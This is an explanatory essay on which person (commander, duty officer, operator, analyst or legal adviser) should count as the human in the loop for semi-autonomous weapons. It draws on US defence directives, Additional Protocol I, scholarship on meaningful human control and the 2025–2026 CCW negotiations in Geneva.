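# Who should be the human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons

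## The weapons, the people around them and what control asks of a person

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software carries out part of an attack, such as finding a target, tracking it or steering towards it, while a person chooses what to attack. Armed forces have used homing missiles of this kind for decades, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are allowing software to take over more tasks. Governments with such weapons often promise to keep a "human in the loop", which broadly means that no force is used without a person's decision. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

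A policy that requires a human in the loop could refer to any of several people. Usually, a commander orders the operation, an officer approves the target, an analyst identifies it, a lawyer advises on it and an operator works the controls. The protection a policy provides depends on which of them it requires. For example, an operator who can halt the weapon may have no way of knowing that the building on the screen is a clinic, and a lawyer may be able to object to a strike without being able to halt the weapon.

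### Two kinds of weapon

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States has had its own definitions since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The department revised the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version as inadequate and said it did not radically change the original policy.

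In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In mid-August the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) still listed the 2023 edition in its *DoW Issuances*. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should check for a newer text. The definitions below come from the 2023 edition.

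The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget air-to-air missile is a standard example. The pilot selects an enemy aircraft on radar and launches the missile. It flies towards the aircraft's expected position, switches on its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight and homes in on what the seeker finds.

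The seeker, however, homes in on whatever is in its field of view, whether or not it is the aircraft the pilot meant to hit. The department still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. Human selection of the target therefore depends partly on the crew's training.

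The department also limits what an operator can select. A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a type of target, such as a given model of tank. If an operator sends out a weapon to attack any tank of that model, the operator has not selected a target in this sense, and the weapon is autonomous.

A supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Many warships carry one as their last line of defence, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the radar searches the sky, a computer determines whether an approaching object is a threat, and the gun opens fire without a person selecting the target. A sailor at a console can order it to cease fire. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous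 weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects such as missiles, not people.

The practical difference between the two kinds of weapon is what happens when the operator does nothing. There is no attack unless the pilot acts, whereas the gun fires unless the sailor stops it. Just Security observed in July 2026 that people routinely conflate the two categories in public debate. A single weapon can also move between them. The Phalanx has a manual mode in which a sailor must approve firing, so whoever sets the mode decides the role of the person at the console.

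### Where to draw the loop

A human is *in the loop* if a person must select the target or approve the attack before the weapon uses force. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon can use force without approval but a person can stop it. The pilot is in the loop, and the sailor is on the loop when the gun is in automatic mode.

These phrases are more common in speeches than in rules. Before the 2023 revision of the directive, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy. The 2023 glossary does not define it either. The phrase has since entered at least one official text. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes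 current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions". It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

That wording is stricter than the usual definition. If software proposes a target and an officer accepts it, the usual definition counts the officer as a human in the loop because the officer approved the attack. But the officer did not initiate anything. Two governments could therefore both promise to keep a human in the loop and mean different things.

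The label also depends on how much of the process counts as the loop. If the loop for the ship's gun is a single burst of fire at a single missile, the sailor is on the loop and nobody is in it. But if the loop starts with the captain's decision to put the gun in automatic mode for the night, the captain is in the loop, because the gun would not have fired by itself without that decision.

A wider loop can also make the human part look smaller. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, argues for treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. An operator who confirms each target on a list compiled by such software is plainly in the loop for the missile, but enters the kill chain only at the end, after the software has settled which of a thousand possible objects deserve attention.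 Some writers would drop the language of loops altogether for reasons like this. A policy that keeps it needs to specify both what the human must decide and who that human is.

### The people in one attack

In a hypothetical strike, an operator uses a loitering munition against a truck thought to carry rockets. The munition is a small armed drone that circles an area until the operator marks a target, then dives on it. Five people matter most in this strike.

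The *commander* has lawful authority over the unit and responsibility for what it does. She has set the operation's aim and works under rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and on whose approval her forces may attack. She is asleep, or busy with another part of the battle, and has delegated approval of strikes like this one to the duty officer in the operations centre. As the *holder of engagement authority*, the duty officer may approve an attack within the limits she has set, but she remains responsible for the delegation. An *intelligence analyst* has watched the truck for two hours and reports that men loaded rockets into it. A *legal adviser* considers whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians nearby would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The *operator* marks the truck on a screen, starts the dive and can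 break it off until the last few seconds.

In a small unit, one person may fill two or three of these roles. The roles still differ in whether they carry the power to order an attack, the power to block one or the duty to advise on one. The table shows the usual arrangement, though the details vary between armed forces.

| Person | Power to order | Power to block | Duty to advise |
|---|---|---|---|
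| Commander | Yes | Yes | No; receives the advice |
| Holder of engagement authority | Yes, within delegated limits | Yes | Reports to the commander |
| Operator | No | In practice, by not launching or by breaking off | Reports what the sensors show |
| Intelligence analyst | No | No | Yes, on what the target is |
| Legal adviser | No | Not usually | Yes, on what the law allows |

The power to give orders runs down the chain of command, which the White House defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through whom authority, direction and control pass. Advisers are normally outside that chain. Their advice can carry great weight, and a commander who ignores a lawyer's warning takes a serious personal risk, but the commander still makes the decision.

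The power to block is less clear-cut because it has a formal and a physical side. The duty officer may have the right to stop the strike but be able to do so only by shouting across a room or speaking over a radio. The operator can stop it with a thumb but may have standing orders about when to do so. A veto is the formal right to block an attack without the power to order one, so its holder can prevent a bad attack but never cause one. Using a veto can still be dangerous. If someone mistakenly orders the ship's gun to cease fire, the ship may be lost.

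The Department of Defense directive requires weapons that let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not specify how to divide that judgment between them. It also places a duty of care on those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons. It involves lawyers mainly before the department develops or fields a weapon, when they review its legality.

### What control asks of a person

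A person with formal power over a weapon must also be able to exercise it well. Diplomats and scholars often call this requirement "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which humans must have enough knowledge, power and time to govern a weapon's use of force. Two academic works make the idea more precise.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is in the right sense their own. The paper adapts these two ideas into two conditions for systems that combine people and machines.

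*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The test is what would happen if the facts changed. Suppose a school bus pulls up beside the truck during the dive. If the operator sees it and breaks off, or if the munition itself can detect the change and abort, the attack has tracked a reason that everyone involved would accept. If the radio link has failed and the munition dives regardless, the attack has not tracked that reason, even if the duty officer considered the strike carefully a minute earlier.

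*Tracing* requires that someone involved in the system's design or use can properly answer for the outcome. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A conscript ordered to press a button on an unfamiliar console does not meet the first condition. An engineer who knows the seeker thoroughly but does not realize that others might blame him for its use in a crowded town does not meet the second.

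On this account, having someone press a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. This improves on the language of loops, but the two conditions, tracking and tracing, still do not identify the right human. Tracking is a property of the whole arrangement, and it does not determine whose reasons take priority when the commander's (destroy the rockets before nightfall) conflict with the operator's (wait until the street clears). Tracing requires at least one suitable person, who could in principle be a designer far from any battlefield.

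In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the individual overseer. They wrote about high-risk AI in general, with the European Union's AI Act as their legal example, but their conditions for effective oversight also apply fairly well to weapons. The overseer needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argued that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. The fourth is needed because a responsible person may still not care. An operator who wants to be seen to keep up the pace of strikes could have a working abort switch, good information and self-control, and still be a poor safeguard.

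Sterz and her colleagues also identified factors that help or hinder an overseer, including the system's design, the person's own characteristics and the working environment. An officer who meets the conditions when rested may fail them after twenty hours awake, so holding a particular job doesn't guarantee that someone is in control.

From these two accounts one can derive five plain tests for any candidate:

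1. **Authority.** May this person order or stop the attack, and will the order reach the weapon?
2. **Information.** Can this person see the facts on which the decision turns?
3. **Competence.** Does this person understand the weapon, the military situation and the relevant law well enough to judge, and is he or she in a fit state to do so?
4. **Time.** Is there long enough to notice a problem, think about it and act?
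5. **Accountability.** Will this person have to answer for the decision, and does he or she know that beforehand?

Authority corresponds to causal power, though in an armed force that power must be lawful as well as physical. Information corresponds to access to the facts, and it is easy to confuse information about the weapon with information about the target. The Department of Defense requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status, which shows operators what the weapon is doing. The analyst may know far more than the person at the controls about whether there are children in the truck.

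Competence combines the understanding that tracing requires with the self-control that Sterz and her colleagues require. The US directive has a similar requirement for one group, since the armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in exercising judgment over force. Accountability comes from the other half of tracing. It also partly meets the need for "fitting intentions", because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to take care over it, although this doesn't guarantee that they will. Accountability is worth little by itself, because an army can always name someone to take the blame, even if that person had no real chance to prevent the harm.

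Time deserves to be a separate condition because a person who meets every other condition can still fail for lack of it. Neither paper lists it separately, and one could treat it as part of causal power. The directive describes a supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, and in that time even a well-trained sailor with an excellent display may manage only a reflex.

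The tests apply to a person and a decision together. The captain deciding in the afternoon whether to leave the gun in automatic mode overnight has hours to think, a chart of nearby shipping and air routes, and command of the ship. The sailor watching the gun that night has a radar track and a few seconds. If a friendly helicopter strays into the gun's sector, only the sailor might see it in time, and whether that is enough depends largely on what the captain decided earlier.

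## What the law and current policy say about who must decide

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds the people who plan an attack, decide on it or can call it off, whatever their rank, and seldom specifies which post must make a decision. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. It does not mention autonomy in weapons, so lawyers must work out how duties written for human decision-makers apply when software does part of the job.

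### Additional Protocol I by addressee

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(1) | Nobody by name | Constant care to spare civilians during military operations |
| Article 57(2)(a) | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack |
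| Article 57(2)(b) | Nobody by name | Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the expected civilian harm excessive |
| Article 82 | States and parties to a conflict | Make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, at the appropriate level |
| Article 87 | States and parties to a conflict, which must impose the duties on commanders | Prevent, suppress and report breaches, and make sure subordinates know their obligations |

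In the strike on the rocket truck, the duty officer clearly decides upon the attack. The commander who set the operation's aim and the limits of the delegation may count as someone who planned it. Whether the operator also decides depends on the orders. An operator who marks the one truck that the duty officer approved is carrying out the duty officer's decision, but an operator sent to find and strike rocket trucks along a road chooses the target, and so also has the duties in Article 57(2)(a).

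Some delegations at the conference that drafted the Protocol feared that its wording would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, thought this worry had some basis in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol. But it concluded that a very large majority of delegations wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where even low-ranking officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians. The high command therefore has to train its people well enough to make those decisions.

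When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation limiting the obligations in Article 57(2) to commanding officers at battalion or group level and above. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so the reservation would have excluded a platoon leader who launches a loitering munition. Switzerland withdrew it in 2005. The reservation is useful mainly as evidence that the article, in its ordinary meaning, sets no minimum rank, since a state that wanted one had to add it.

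The duty to cancel or suspend an attack reaches further down the chain of command. The ICRC's commentary applies it primarily to those who carry out an attack. It gives the example of an airman ordered to fire on troops along a road, who must disobey the order if he finds only children on their way to school. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it recorded a narrower understanding that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On either reading, an operator who sees a school bus beside the truck and has a working abort control must break off the attack. Under the British reading, however, an armed force could reduce the number of people who have this duty by taking the abort control away from them.

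Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to provide legal advisers to commanders, but it does not give the advisers a duty to approve attacks or the power to block them. The qualifications "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" let each state decide whether a lawyer should sit in a brigade headquarters or be on call for a company.

Article 87 requires commanders to act when they know that subordinates, or other people under their control, are about to break the law. Commanders cannot fulfill their duties under the article just by approving or refusing strikes. In the ICRC's commentary, "commander" includes everyone with command responsibility, down to a leader with only a few soldiers. The commander of the unit that fires the munition must therefore still supervise after she has delegated engagement authority. Her possible criminal liability for failing to do so is a separate matter.

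### States outside the Protocol

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel and Türkiye are not parties to it either. Customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, still binds all three. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL includes the duties to take constant care, verify targets, assess proportionality, cancel unlawful attacks and provide commanders with legal advisers. It also includes commanders' responsibility for their subordinates' crimes.

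The US government objected to the study's method in 2006, so the ICRC's list does not establish what the US accepts, but the two agree on the central point. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires combatants to take feasible precautions when planning and conducting attacks. It also treats the law of war as imposing obligations on persons, and a weapon cannot have obligations.

The customary rules in the ICRC's study place the duties to verify, assess and cancel on "each party to the conflict", whereas Article 57(2)(a) of the Protocol places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A state outside the Protocol therefore has somewhat more freedom to choose who in its forces performs each task, although it must still make sure that somebody does.

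Non-parties are careful to preserve this latitude. In September 2026, at the end of three years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Türkiye accepted a text containing several "must" provisions but said that they applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. According to the automated transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye added that in accepting the text it was not acknowledging those provisions as settled customary law.

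### One responsible person or several

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) examine who must comply with these rules when a weapon acts with autonomy. They wrote it for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) after a year-long project with government and academic experts. Their study concerns weapons that select targets themselves, but semi-autonomous weapons raise the same question whenever several people contribute to a strike.

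Researchers have found that international humanitarian law (IHL) gives no clear answer, and that governments have put forward two readings. Under the first, one person, usually a commander, must be responsible for deciding to use the weapon and for managing its operation. Operators may carry out part of that decision and higher headquarters may shape it, but the commander is considered best placed to make legal judgments that depend on context. Under the second, everyone in the chain of command and control who contributes to targeting shares the duty to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Critics of this reading fear that if responsibility is spread over many people, none of them will bear it. Supporters reply that modern forces already make decisions this way, and that the arrangement is sound as long as it is clear who decides what, when and over whom.

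The disagreement between the two readings may be smaller than it looks, since Boulanin and colleagues cite the same 2020 German government commentary for both. A government can hold that one commander must answer for the decision to attack and that several people have legal duties in the process. Article 57 is compatible with that position because "those who plan or decide" is plural and the duty to cancel an attack can bind someone who neither planned it nor decided on it.

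Governments and experts disagree more fundamentally about what IHL requires of humans. Some think people must personally make the judgments about distinction and proportionality. Others regard IHL as a way of preventing unlawful effects, so that the mix of people and machines matters only for its results. On that view, there is little reason to care which human is in the loop as long as the strikes are lawful. An intermediate position keeps legal responsibility with humans but lets them rely on technical systems, and perhaps expects them to, where doing so would reduce unlawful harm. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The SIPRI study points out that this principle leaves open how much of the judging a responsible person may hand to a machine.

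In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of his 2022 journal article, the legal scholar McFarland accepts that no rule of IHL prescribes a particular type or degree of human intervention. He argues that personnel must still be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally bear in the operation. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does as circumstances change.

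On this argument, a person's duty determines the equipment and access that person needs. If the duty officer must do everything feasible to verify the target, she needs more than a line of text naming it. If the operator must take constant care during the dive, the munition needs a video feed and an abort control that work for as long as care can still affect the outcome. This partly closes the gap in the British understanding of the duty to cancel, because an armed force that removed the operator's control would deprive the operator of the means to meet a legal duty that operators ordinarily have.

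McFarland concedes that the standard is hard to quantify. Armed forces already use, often lawfully, missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that lie unattended for long periods. He therefore treats the requirement as one of risk management. As software takes over more of a weapon's operation, the responsible person's task becomes watching for and responding to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. He lists risks particular to autonomy, including situations that the control software's developers did not plan for and a "runaway failure" that nobody can interrupt.

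His argument applies to whoever holds the duty, so it does not determine who that should be. If an army moves target approval from a duty officer to a colonel, the colonel must also have the necessary information and power. This rules out the common shortcut of giving a senior person the formal decision while somebody else keeps everything needed to make it well.

### The Geneva draft of December 2025

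States have negotiated over more specific rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

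Most semi-autonomous weapons fall outside that description because an operator selects their targets. On the closing day of the talks in September 2026, the Chair said that a "specific group of targets" meant a grouping, such as a particular formation, that personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" had themselves determined. A class of targets from which the weapon selects its own does not qualify. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction between a specific target group and a type of target. The Chair's wording includes the people who carry out an attack, so an operator can be the human who chooses.

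He added that coverage depends on a weapon's capability, whatever its main purpose. The draft Geneva rules would therefore seem to cover some weapons whose targets are selected directly by people most of the time, such as a ship's gun that has an automatic mode, even while the crew is running it manually.

For weapons it does cover, the December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep their use and effects within the law. It then lists what states "should" do to ensure this:

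- operate the weapon under "a responsible chain of command and control", which includes "assessment of legal obligations by a human";
- make sure that those responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
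- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft does not specify what post the human who assesses legal obligations must hold. Because the assessment is part of operating under a responsible chain of command, this person presumably belongs to the chain or answers to it. A commander or duty officer would easily qualify, and a legal adviser attached to the headquarters or a trained operator might. The training provision is a little more specific. It calls for guidance and instruction for people in the chain of command and for human operators, but does not specify which decisions each group should make.

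The 2021 Chair's summary, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, did name specific roles. It would have had states ensure that "a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context". That wording would have made it harder for a state to claim that a lawyer or an engineer supplied the necessary judgment. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported from a briefing by the Chair that by December 2025 the drafters had also changed "user" to "operator" in the definition of the weapons. The definition therefore mentions the operator as the person who does not intervene, while the provisions on who should judge hardly mention the operator at all.

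### What changed in September 2026

The Chair circulated a draft final report in July and proposed new wording when the group met again on 31 August. The new wording changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". It also stated that humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law. The automated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows how important these small changes were.

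Israel welcomed the reversal because it thought "human judgment and control" suggested continuous human control over the weapon. It opposed requiring humans to determine compliance because this could demand a human determination for each use, which in its view IHL does not require. Israel argued that design choices, mission planning and limits set before activation could ensure compliance instead. It also wanted to delete the legal and ethical assessment from the provision on the chain of command. Under this approach, the relevant human might be a planner or an engineer who finished work long before the attack.

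Norway raised the opposite objection to the same sentence. It read the sentence as suggesting that a determination before activation would always be enough, and argued that the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require people to reassess as circumstances change. It wanted humans to "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgments, including any new judgment that changed circumstances called for. Norway also asked the Chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which his new wording had dropped, because someone would then have to reauthorise the weapon after a set number of attacks. This would give whoever holds engagement authority a recurring role in a long operation.

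Singapore doubted that people could keep such a capacity throughout. It said a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in an air defence system when threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that its wording did not require constant direct control. It meant that when the law requires a judgment, the person making it must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. This is close to McFarland's position, and it allows the captain who switches on the ship's gun to count as the human in the loop.

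The ICRC took a similar position on the law, telling delegates that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require humans to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It was firmer about the practical measures. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated before the session, called on states to preserve the level of detail in the July draft. It also sought to restore a provision from earlier versions that limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would make the legal judgment easier for whoever has to make it, since a requisitioned bus is more likely than a tank to return to civilian use before the strike.

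The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Türkiye's closing statement mentioned the text's references to "control and human judgment", which indicates that the report kept the reversed phrase. Türkiye also said it understood that these references created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. States had put more emphasis than in December on the idea that control can be indirect. The September proceedings show no move to assign the legal judgment to a particular post.

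At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026, states agreed to give a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reported. That form could still be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which drew on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". It also reported that a majority of countries supported a binding agreement, and that opponents included the United States and Russia. Until the new group finishes, the September text is a basis for further work, and the binding duties remain those in Article 57 and customary law.

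### The US standard

The United States relies on the Pentagon directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators, and has defended that standard in Geneva for years. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani.

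American delegates describe "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission, and even between functions of one weapon. A defensive system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. The delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed threshold would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who don't follow one.

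The article also describes a rough division of labour in which commanders set the mission's parameters, operators monitor the weapon and intervene when required, and legal advisers review it before it reaches the field. This is more informative than the phrase "commanders and operators", which a service could satisfy with a well-informed commander and a barely trained operator, or the reverse. But it comes from an article about the US position, not from the directive.

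"Care" is also a weaker demand than "control". Pakistan's delegate made this point in September, in response to a US proposal that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. He said that if this only required personnel to act with care and diligence, a diligent commander would have met the obligation whatever the weapon could do. The objection is a good one, because care describes how a person behaves, not whether they are able to act. Someone who studies a faulty feed attentively and in good faith has taken care, but may still have had no chance of preventing the strike on the clinic.

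### Roles the rules require, permit or leave open

The law comes closest to requiring that the human in the loop be a commander. States must have commanders who supervise their forces and suppress breaches, and the Geneva draft places autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command. Neither this duty nor the draft requires the commander to approve each attack personally. Someone must decide whether to attack and take the accompanying precautions, but under the Protocol that person can be a junior officer or an operator with the authority to choose a target.

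The law does not require a separate operator either. But if a weapon has an operator with the authority and means to stop an attack, the duty to cancel applies directly to that person. An order to leave such decisions to headquarters would not release the operator from that duty if they could see that the people on the road were children.

Article 82 requires legal advisers to be available to commanders when necessary, but it does not make an adviser's consent a condition of an attack. It also does not forbid a state from adding that condition through its own orders. The state would still have to ensure that its commanders and planners performed their duties under Article 57, because the adviser's signature would not transfer those duties.

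The intelligence analyst appears in none of these rules, even though fulfilling the duty to verify a target often depends on the analyst's work. The planner or decision-maker has the legal duty and must find out how good the analysis is. When AI generates the target list, the planner or decision-maker must know enough about the software and the people who checked its output to judge whether more verification is feasible.

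The greatest uncertainty is whether a judgment made before activation can be enough. Governments still disagree, and the answer affects whom a state must equip. If a judgment made hours earlier is enough, the captain who sets the gun's mode may be the only person who needs to understand the legal position. If circumstances can require a fresh judgment during the attack, someone awake at that moment must have the information to make it and a way to reach the weapon.

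## The case for the commander, and how authority is delegated

The commander is the only person who can order an attack, must judge its military value and will answer for the result. The operator and the analyst may know more about the target, but they may not know why headquarters wants it destroyed that day.

The case for the commander rests mainly on proportionality, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the rest of the operation, which the operator's screen doesn't show. If a battalion will cross a bridge within range of the rockets at nightfall, destroying the truck before then could save dozens of soldiers. But if headquarters cancels the crossing, destroying the truck may matter much less, and civilian harm that was acceptable before could now be excessive.

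A commander also has more options. An operator can attack, wait or break off, but a commander can send helicopters instead, close the road to civilians or have a drone follow the truck until it leaves the village. Someone who controls only one weapon has few ways to take the precautions Article 57 requires.

US doctrine follows this reasoning, according to *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Cherry and Johnson, who were officers teaching international law at the US Naval War College. They describe the joint targeting cycle, the six-phase process that US forces use to choose targets and match weapons to them. Staff check that each target is lawful and estimate the collateral damage each available weapon might do. The commander then approves, rejects or modifies the planned attack and decides whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Cherry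 and Johnson add that a commander may not lawfully use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would achieve the same result with less collateral damage and no undue risk to friendly forces.

These are good reasons to want a commander's judgment behind every attack. They don't show that a commander must approve each one personally, which would be impossible in a brigade that launches a hundred munitions a day.

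### Control as a set of command duties

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, offers a way around this difficulty. Miller, a US Army lawyer, would define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. He points out that commanders have never directed every pull of a trigger. They control the operation as a whole, by issuing rules of engagement, limiting where and when their forces may fight, protecting certain places and raising the level of approval for attacks that could cause heavy collateral damage. On his model, a weapon is under meaningful human control if its design allows commanders to:

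- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

Miller illustrates the model with an imaginary weapon that hunts tanks by itself and misidentifies targets slightly more often than a person would. Enemy tanks travel on main roads, some of which run through towns. The commander could confine the weapon to stretches of road far from the towns and to hours when few civilians travel, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. That would free her helicopters to support the infantry in the towns, where human pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. To use the weapon closer to the towns, she might have to add no-fire areas around medical and religious buildings and crowded districts. If it still could not reliably tell a tank from a civilian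 vehicle in a street, she would need a person to choose or supervise its attacks.

Under this model, direct human control is one safeguard among several, and the commander decides when the weapon's error rate and surroundings require it. When an enemy may jam the radio link, Miller would have her decide beforehand what a supervised weapon does if it loses contact. The weapon may continue attacking only if she could lawfully have used it without supervision in those circumstances, and otherwise it must stop.

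The duty to investigate is meant to stop errors from recurring. Miller accepts that a commander may not be at fault the first time a well-tested weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. If she then keeps using it without finding out why, she can no longer call the next error unforeseeable. Investigation works well for a guidance fault with a single cause, but image-recognition software can fail for a different reason each time, so a commander who has dealt with one error may have no warning of the next. Miller partly anticipates this problem when he says that unless investigators can work out why the software acted as it did, commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

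Miller wrote about weapons that select their own targets and deliberately excluded semi-autonomous ones. His three requirements still make sense for a loitering munition whose operator marks the target, but a commander could meet all of them without knowing that a particular attack was under way. Miller explains why the commander should set the conditions for an attack, but someone else will often have to apply them.

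### How authority passes down

In a US operation, authority to use force starts with the President and the Secretary of War. The joint force commander, who leads forces from more than one service, holds engagement authority for the operation within the limits they set. Their direction also shapes the commander's guidance.

Commanders delegate this authority through orders and rules of engagement. An order gives a subordinate a task, usually with a set area and period, and the rules of engagement limit the force the subordinate may use. Cherry and Johnson describe these rules as the commander's primary means of regulating force in armed conflict. The rules permit less than the law does because they also reflect national policy and the aims of the operation. For a weapon with autonomous functions, they can limit the types of target, the range, the time in the air and the munitions. Subordinates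 cannot pass on more authority than they received, so if a battalion commander has no authority to strike inside a town, the battalion's companies have none either.

Commanders at each level can also keep some decisions for themselves. A commander can reserve the decision to attack a whole type of target, anything in a particular district, or any target where the attack is likely to hurt civilians. US staffs also maintain a restricted target list of lawful targets that forces may attack only in certain ways. A power station might be on the list because destroying it would also shut down a hospital.

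*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), written for the US Army War College, considers which level should hold the authority for autonomous weapons. Deveraux argues that the Pentagon's directive closely regulates the development of these weapons but gives commanders little help in using them. The word "appropriate" appears in the directive nearly two dozen times. He proposes a four-part framework: certification of the people who plan for and operate the weapons, authority to release them, restrictions on their use, and accountability when something goes wrong.

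Deveraux would vary release authority by theatre and type of weapon, as the US Army already does for long-range missiles and for mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. A joint task force or division would hold the authority for the most controversial systems, such as those that operate deep in enemy territory. A brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every decision for the Secretary of War or a regional commander, since front-line units could then rarely use the weapons.

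He suggests the department could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. Under a checklist, planning staff would have to set the flight paths, the engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. They would also adjust the permitted targets for each phase of the operation.

Sorting authority by weapon doesn't account for location, on which the danger to civilians depends heavily. A short-range munition over a market can do more harm than a long-range one over a desert. Miller mentions raising the level of approval as expected collateral damage rises, which follows that danger more closely. The two methods can work together, with the weapon determining the lowest level that may release it and the expected harm determining when a case must go higher.

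Under the 2005 US standing rules of engagement, unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A crew leader under rocket fire can therefore respond without waiting for brigade headquarters. The response must be necessary and proportionate to the threat, and the law protecting civilians still applies. A crew that has been refused approval for an attack cannot use self-defence as a pretext to carry it out. A launcher parked with its engine off may be a lawful target, but destroying it needs the usual approval unless there are signs that it is about to fire.

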